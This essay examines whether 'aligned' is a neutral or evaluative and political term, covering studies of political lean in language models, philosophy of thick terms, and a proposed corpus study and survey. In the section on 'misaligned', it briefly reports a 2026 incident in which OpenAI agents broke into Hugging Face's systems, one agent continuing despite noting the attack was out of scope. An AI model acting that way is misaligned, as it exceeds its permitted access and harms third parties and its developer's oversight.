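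The result also depends on where the midpoint is set. The models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study looked moderate on the main partisan dimension when compared with members of Congress, but all fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters. The researchers therefore avoid the term "political bias", which implies a neutral point that nobody has defined. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a scale on which a "balanced" answer lies between a left-wing sample text and a right-wing one. Pairing a mild left-wing text with a furious right-wing one would move the midpoint to the right, so an answer that was balanced before would count as left-wing.

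### Companies grading their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own evaluations of political bias in late 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) and Fortune (2025) both noted that the US government was campaigning against "woke" AI at the time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to equally charged conservative ones. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more fully and refusing without good reason.

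OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier ones, and that charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. It called the new models "most aligned with objectivity targets", so it was using "aligned" to mean close to its own standard of neutrality. But the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested.

The company also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If one response in 5,000 were about politics, half of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be 0.01 per cent.

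Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives to test whether models helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the models tested. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

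Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Adding graders won't settle whether such an answer is biased, because that depends on the standard. Companies could also ask the public. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

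A model that helps both sides equally can still lean toward one. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison with voters, two Claude models were among the least liberal models, but still only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat. That may fall short of Anthropic's standard, but the researchers had told the models to pretend to be voters, which is not how most people use Claude.

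### What could produce a lean

A political lean that appears during alignment training could come from the raters, the data, the developer's written policy or the training method.

| Source | How to test it | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Hire people with different politics and change nothing else | The model learns the opinions of whoever the company recruits |
| Data | Balance the political content of the examples | The lean may be an accident that the developer would like to correct |
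| Written policy | Rewrite the rules | The developer chose the lean, or chose rules that lead to it |
| Method | Use the same method with many different targets | The technique favours one side even when the developer doesn't |

Ceron and colleagues found the largest imbalance in an alignment dataset, which is some evidence that the data affect a model's politics. The evidence that raters do is more indirect. Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback-trained models moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, but the study did not test whether different raters would have changed the result. A written policy can push the other way, as Anthropic's instructions to Claude show.

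The evidence that the training method itself causes the leftward shift is weak. Reinforcement learning, at least, isn't necessary for it. Tam notes that Meta used none in Llama 3.1's alignment training, but the larger Llama 3.1 model still moved left in Aldahoul and colleagues' study.

If a model's political lean comes from the raters, the data or the policy, a developer with different politics could change them and get a different model. Only a lean that appears regardless of the training target would suggest that alignment itself is political.

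### Training towards a chosen politics

For *Propaganda is All You Need* (2024, revised April 2025), Kronlund-Drouault deliberately trained models towards Marxism. One experiment trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Trotskyist writing, then measured the distances between the lists of numbers that represent words in the model. A shorter distance should mean a closer meaning. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, and the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345.

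Kronlund-Drouault admits to cherry-picking these words. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on non-political text, such as gardening books, so further training alone may have caused some of the change. In other experiments, Kronlund-Drouault used a preference-based method on a Llama-based model and on Google's Gemma, and had other language models judge Gemma's politics before and after. Kronlund-Drouault concludes that alignment can create or shift a political leaning. The experiments are small, but the conclusion is plausible and fits the neutral view, since a Marxist can use the same kinds of technique that companies use.

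The paper also offers a Marxian interpretation, in which companies align their models with the "dominant ideology" to protect their class interests. The experiments don't test this. Teaching a model Marxism shows that it can learn Marxism, but doesn't explain why ChatGPT answers as it does.

xAI promoted its model Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so Grok offers some evidence about what happens when a developer aims further to the right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. Grok's score suggests that a developer's aims make a difference, but Grok was not as conservative as the other models were liberal. xAI may have found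 it harder to move a model to the right, or it may have been aiming for the centre.

A fair test would give North and South copies of the same base model and equal amounts of equally good training material. None of these studies did that. Even then, the researchers would have to allow for the base model's starting position. If it is at −1 on a political scale and the companies want −3 and +3, North has to move it two points and South four. South might need more training for that reason alone, and the difference would come from the pretraining data, not from a political bias in the training method.

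### From a biased practice to a biased concept

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that alignment necessarily makes models lean left. He takes alignment to mean making models helpful, honest and harmless. In his view, harmlessness requires opposing discrimination and exclusion, which is a progressive aim, and honesty requires contradicting falsehoods such as climate-change denial, which are more common on the far right. He concludes that researchers who want to remove the lean are arguing against alignment.

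The argument depends on what counts as harm. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child, so they could accept a rule against helping with serious harm and reach the opposite conclusion to Hagendorff's progressives. Honesty doesn't settle most policy disputes either. A model can report the evidence on climate change accurately without favouring a carbon tax. Hagendorff's stronger point is that companies' rules omit values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to many conservatives. But that is a fact about the rules companies have written, and he describes a possible "right-wing alignment" that would include those values. If that would still be alignment, the left lean can't be part of the definition.

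He also concedes that many studies of political lean use poor methods, but he finds it convincing that so many studies reach the same result. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, such as relying on forced-choice questionnaires. The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence that some widely used forms of alignment training move models to the left, at least by American standards.

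If researchers eventually found the same political lean in models regardless of the training target, developers would have to correct for it or look for another method, and conservatives would have good reason to distrust the existing one. But this would still be a discovery about a method, and researchers could make it only by first distinguishing the target from the result.

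## Is the evaluation part of the word's meaning?

A conservative who concludes that current alignment training moves models to the left might call a left-leaning model "aligned" and say that he deplores it. He contradicts himself if approval is part of the word's meaning, but not if people merely tend to hear approval in it.

Philosophers have had the same argument about words such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish". They call these thick terms because they seem to both describe and evaluate. Thin terms such as "bad" do little besides evaluate and can apply to almost anything, whereas an act is selfish only if someone puts themselves first.

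### Separating description from evaluation

Bernard Williams gave thick terms their name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the facts guide people in applying such a term, and that applying it "often provides someone with a reason for action". He also believed, as some other philosophers do, that such a term can't be split into a neutral description and a separate verdict. An argument by John McDowell supports this view. Suppose a religious community calls certain songs and jokes "lewd". An outsider who can't imagine what they object to could memorise their examples, but he would probably misjudge a new song. If the word contained a neutral description, he could learn it and judge the new song correctly.

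R. M. Hare had taken the opposite view in *The Language of Morals* (1952), and he later gave the example of someone who agrees that an act was cruel but says the cruelty was "just what made it such fun". Philippa Foot claimed that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing disrespect must accept that it is rude, and so condemn it. Hare replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who accepts a plain statement of someone's ethnicity would have to accept a racial slur for that person, and so feel contempt for them. Nobody has to accept that conclusion, so a speaker can accept a description without the attitude that usually goes with the word.

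Hare's view fits "aligned" well when the speaker names a target. An outsider who detests both North and South can predict which assistants their engineers will call aligned just by comparing each assistant's behaviour with its owners' wishes. Williams's view better fits MIRI's 2014 definition of an aligned machine as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. To predict how MIRI's researchers would apply that definition, the outsider would have to know what they considered beneficial.

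A definition can require a value judgement in this way without making the word a term of praise or blame. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act as one that is good because someone accepts a risk for the sake of a greater good. They call "greater good" an embedded evaluation, which people must make before they can identify the act. The claim that the act itself is good is a global evaluation. "Beneficial" in MIRI's definition is an embedded evaluation, and so is "undesirable" in two of Jha and colleagues' definitions of "misaligned". The usual linguistic tests are for global evaluations, so a word could pass them as neutral even though nobody can apply it without deciding what is desirable.

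Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that thick terms have global evaluations in their meaning, though he acknowledges in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that this is the standard view. On his account, "cruel" describes an act, and listeners infer blame because everybody knows that people who use the word nearly always disapprove of such acts. The blame usually stays in the background, where the speaker takes it for granted, until somebody challenges it.

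### How the tests work

One test is to deny the evaluation after using the word and see whether the result is a contradiction. "Tom is a bachelor, but he isn't unmarried" is a contradiction because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. "I have to work, but I may still come to your party" isn't a contradiction, because the first half only suggests that the speaker will stay away.

In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) asked 779 English speakers whether a speaker contradicts herself when she says things such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

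| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation, such as "we should buy it" after "this chocolate is good value" | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that a word usually carries, such as "not all" after "some of the cookies" | 3.04 |
| Praise, after calling someone "friendly", "honest" and so on | 6.22 |
| Blame, after calling someone "rude", "cruel" and so on | 7.21 |
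| Part of a definition, such as "furniture" after "couch" | 7.33 |

Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the results favour the view that evaluation belongs to the meaning, although praise was noticeably easier to take back than a definition. Väyrynen replies in the encyclopedia that speakers can also set an evaluation aside less directly. Someone might say that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year. She uses "lewd" literally and clearly doesn't mean it as criticism. Many speakers find such sentences acceptable, but others don't, and participants in the 2021 experiment didn't rate any.

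The other test is to use the word in a denial or a question. "Tom isn't a bachelor" and "Is Tom a bachelor?" don't commit the speaker to Tom's being unmarried, because neither asserts what "Tom is a bachelor" asserts. If a word still conveys an evaluation in denials and questions, that evaluation probably isn't part of what the plain statement asserts.

In *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, Väyrynen (2009) applies this to "chaste". A woman might see nothing good in sexual restraint as such. If "chaste" meant "restrained, and good for being so", she would believe that nobody is chaste, and she could readily say that an unmarried couple aren't. But she will usually avoid saying so, because the denial also seems to treat chastity as a virtue. Oscar Wilde reacted similarly at his 1895 libel trial, where he was willing to call a story disgusting but declined to call it blasphemous, saying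 that the word was not one of his.

Brent Kyle defends the standard view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* and offers another explanation. When people say that someone isn't happy, they usually suggest that he is unhappy. The woman may avoid "not chaste" because it likewise suggests "unchaste". She may avoid asking whether someone is chaste because the question treats chastity as a real possibility. Kyle needs two explanations where Väyrynen needs one, which counts somewhat against Kyle's view but doesn't refute it.

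### Applying the tests to "aligned"

When a target is named, two tests suggest that "aligned" has no approval in its meaning. First, it makes sense to say "The model is perfectly aligned with a tyrant, and it is in no way good for being so." Second, the question "Is the model aligned with the tyrant?" conveys no approval of serving tyrants. The sentence "The model is perfectly aligned with a tyrant, and that is terrible" is not a contradiction either, but it is weaker evidence, because a person can also say that a witness was honest with a murderer and that the consequences were terrible, while still thinking honesty good in itself.

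The results are less clear for "This is an aligned AI". If the speaker adds "but by that I'm not saying anything positive about it", this sounds strange to someone who takes "aligned" to mean aligned with human interests, but quite normal to someone who takes it to mean aligned with the developer's instructions. Kyle points out that "Chuck is ready" can mean that Chuck is ready for work or ready to party, depending on the conversation. "Aligned" on its own probably works similarly. A critic who adds "with its owner, unfortunately" may be correcting the listener's guess about what the AI is aligned with, more than removing approval from the word.

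"Aligned" still seems to express approval in "Is this AI aligned?" and "If it's aligned, we can release it." Someone who dislikes corporate control of AI may respond to the question by asking "Aligned with whom?", but she can answer it once she knows the target. Wilde, by contrast, objected to judging the story by whether it was blasphemous, so learning more about it could not have led him to accept the word. The critic's reluctance is therefore weak evidence that approval is part of the meaning of "aligned", though some people may dislike the word whatever target the speaker names.

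A person who says "It isn't aligned, it's muzzled" may agree that the chatbot does exactly what its developer wants. Linguists call this metalinguistic negation. The speaker rejects the wording but not the fact, as in "He's not rich, he's filthy rich." A researcher who counted the remark as a claim that alignment training had failed would misread it.

Engineers may also use "aligned" simply as a label, as when one asks another to load "the aligned version" of a model. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, argue that positive terms in general have a weakened use, in which the speaker can convincingly claim to be neutral. If so, engineers' neutral uses of "aligned" would not show that the word is neutral in a company's advertisement.

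### "Misaligned" and "biased"

"This chatbot is misaligned, but I don't mean that as a criticism" sounds odd. But "The censor's chatbot is misaligned with his list of banned books, which is good for its readers" is fine. The prefix "mis-" indicates a departure from a standard, as in "misprint", and people can welcome a departure from a bad standard.

In Willemsen and Reuter's experiment, every negative term was harder to neutralise than its positive counterpart, possibly because people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being cruel for good reasons. If a survey found more blame in "misaligned" than praise in "aligned", the difference might therefore reflect this general pattern rather than anything specific to AI. Willemsen and Reuter also left out opposites with the same stem, such as "honest" and "dishonest", in case the construction itself affected the ratings.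 "Aligned" and "misaligned" are such a pair, so their construction could affect a survey's results too.

"Misaligned but harmless" is a contradiction if the speaker uses "misaligned" to mean harmful, but not if they use it to mean departing from a target. Großmann reports that recent working definitions by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. METR called the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a "misalignment incident". One agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agents disregarded their developer's intentions and broke into another company's systems, so people who use the word in either sense can call this case misalignment.

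"Not aligned" often suggests "misaligned", much as "not happy" suggests "unhappy". But people also call a pretrained model "not aligned" when they mean only that it has not yet had alignment training, and a listener may mistake this for a claim that the model is faulty.

"Biased" is a useful comparison because it has a neutral use. A statistician can say "This scale is biased, but I'm not criticising it." A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has an average squared error of 4, while one that reads three kilos heavy or light equally often has no bias but an average squared error of 9. The statistician may sensibly prefer the biased scale. "This judge is biased, but I'm not criticising him" sounds much worse. The word has two meanings here, and calling both the judge and the scale biased sounds like a pun.

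The sentence "North's assistant and South's assistant are both aligned, each with its own developer" doesn't sound like a pun, which suggests that "aligned" has the same meaning for both assistants and only the target differs. "The wheels and the chatbot are both aligned" does sound at least slightly like a pun. So "aligned" may have several meanings across all its uses, but North and South aren't disagreeing about what the word means.

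### What early use can prove

The genetic fallacy is judging what something is now, or whether it is any good, solely by where it came from. Someone commits it by arguing that "AI alignment" must be neutral because researchers aligned sentences in 1993 without thinking about morality, or that the term must be moral because MIRI defined it in terms of beneficial goals in 2014.

Whether the word had political content from the beginning or gained it later is a historical question, and any answer needs dated examples. Early examples can also refute a claim about what the word has always meant. To show what it means now, though, a historian would have to trace the same use up to the present.

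Words can lose evaluative force as well as gain it. "Tory" was a name for Irish outlaws before it became an insult for a political faction, and members of the British Conservative Party now call themselves Tories. In the seventeenth century, the Catholic Church used "propaganda" in the name of a body for spreading the faith, but the word has since become negative, and few organisations today would apply it to their own work.

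Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) studied one such change in *Wrongful discrimination* by searching historical American texts for adjectives in front of "discrimination". In the early nineteenth century, common ones included "nice", "just" and "careful", and a reviewer in 1846 praised someone for summing up a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". From the 1860s, "unjust" and "unfair" became the most common. They declined sharply from the 1930s, when "racial" took their place. Willemsen and colleagues infer that writers no longer needed to add "unjust" because "discrimination" had come to convey it.

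That explanation is plausible, but "racial" could also have become more common because more writers were discussing segregation, even if the noun had kept its old meaning. Stronger evidence of the word's present meaning comes from two experiments in which people judged attempts to cancel the evaluation. In the larger one, with 1,256 participants, calling something discriminatory "but not morally wrong" received an average contradiction rating of 6.00, compared with 2.46 for "selective". These ratings show that the two words differ now, but not when the difference arose.

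"Alignment" may be changing in a similar way. If people once had to write "aligned with human values" and can now convey the same thing with "aligned", the word itself may now express the approval that the full phrase used to express. But people also shorten phrases without changing what the words mean, as when "he doesn't drink alcohol" becomes "he doesn't drink".

### Deferring to experts

Current use may also depend on people other than the speaker. Hilary Putnam, who sided with Williams about thick terms, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on people who could tell them apart. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge concluded that the patient had been thinking about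 arthritis all along but had a mistaken idea of it.

If experts fix the meaning of "alignment", as doctors do with "arthritis", a user who thinks it means giving chatbots the correct politics may be mistaken. That depends partly on whether he would accept the correction. The commenter who complained to Christiano that the word's meaning had changed probably would, since he seems to have known the earlier meaning. A newspaper columnist might reply that researchers don't get to decide what an ordinary English word means. Alignment researchers also largely decide for themselves what their term covers, whereas botanists don't decide whether elms differ from beeches.

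*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the research literature contains many definitions of "alignment", some of them incompatible. Among those that Jha and colleagues quote, one refers to human values, another to the goals and values that designers envision, and another to the norms of a "user community". LaCroix defines alignment in terms of principals and agents. Großmann reports that De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position, while Shen and colleagues score systems by how well their solutions follow the ethical principles in Claude's constitution. An agent that favours bribery by default and takes a bribe is aligned according to De Marzo and colleagues, but would presumably score badly with Shen and colleagues.

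A person who wants to defer to these experts has to choose among them. He could accept only what their uses of the word share, but that is little more than the idea of agreement with something. He could instead defer to whoever he is listening to. "Aligned" would then mean one thing when he repeats a company's announcement and another when he repeats a warning about extinction. That would support the view that the word has several meanings, even if he never notices the change.

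*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) instead has researchers defer to ordinary speakers. It takes the meaning of alignment to be "fixed by its ordinary use across human discourse", and proposes that a superintelligence could infer that meaning from human texts, audio and video. This would avoid loopholes in a formal definition. But if ordinary speakers and researchers each rely on the other for the word's meaning, neither group has settled it. That material would also include people who use the word to mean censorship.

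### A dated corpus and a survey

A corpus study could establish when each use appeared. Researchers would collect sentences about AI that contain "align", "aligned", "alignment" or "misaligned", from 2014 to the present, with equal numbers from research papers, company documents, newspapers and online discussions. For each sentence, two people working separately would record the target, meaning what the AI is said to be aligned or misaligned with, and whether the writer approves of it. They would treat instructions, developers' intentions, users' preferences, human interests, moral standards and party politics as different targets. If the writer names no target, they should record that instead of guessing, because a guess could introduce the evaluation that the researchers want to measure.

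Existing methods for testing whether a word is evaluative need some adaptation for "aligned". Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen found in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective, as in "truly courageous". But "truly aligned" may only mean that a model isn't faking, and that could be true of a tyrant's model too. Willemsen and colleagues looked at adjectives that writers join with "and". On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the words joined to "discriminatory" averaged −0.51 and those joined to "selective" 0.11. By this method, "safe and aligned" would count as evidence of approval, but if the phrase came mainly from advertisements, we would learn more about advertisers than about the word's meaning.

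A survey could then ask people to rate how contradictory the test sentences are, with sentences about bachelors and parties for comparison. Some participants would see "aligned" with a named target (a tyrant, a developer or humanity), and others would see the word alone. Participants should include AI researchers, members of the public and people with different politics. The survey should also distinguish moral blame from criticism in general. In the larger experiment on "discriminatory", calling something unfair, disrespectful or offensive "but not morally wrong" received an average rating of only 3.81, while denying that one was saying anything negative received 6.94.

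| Position | What the corpus should show | What the survey should show |
|---|---|---|
| "Aligned" is neutral, and its politics came later | Writers use the word for targets they like and dislike, and political targets become common only after chatbots do | Approval is easy to cancel once people know the target, whatever their politics |
| Approval is part of the meaning | Writers seldom call a system aligned with a target they condemn, even in early texts | Cancelling approval sounds nearly as contradictory as "a married bachelor", with or without a target |
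| The word has several meanings | Targets and attitudes differ between research fields and audiences, including in the same year | Ratings fall into groups that match people's backgrounds or the meaning they have in mind |

An average rating could hide the last result. If half the participants answered 9 and half answered 3, the average would be 6, although no one chose it. The researchers would need to publish the spread of answers and ask participants what they thought the target was.

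Whether "aligned" expresses approval is also a separate question from whether it is political. "Healthy" expresses approval without favouring a party, so evidence that "aligned" expresses approval wouldn't show that the word is political. Participants could rate how contradictory they find the sentence "This AI is aligned, but by that I'm not saying anything about its politics." If most of them found no contradiction, the word's political content would probably be at most a suggestion or an association.

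LaCroix's form of the normative view needs a different experiment, because he can accept that a model is aligned with a tyrant and that this is terrible. He claims that calling a model aligned requires a judgement, which researchers could test using South's assistant, which succeeded in 97 of 100 conversations. They could tell some participants that it merely left out the minimum wage in the other three, and others that it gave dangerous medical advice. If those told about the medical advice were less willing to call the assistant "aligned with South", the severity of the failures would affect how people apply the word even when the target is fixed. If supporters and opponents of the minimum wage gave different verdicts on the same record, their politics would affect it too.
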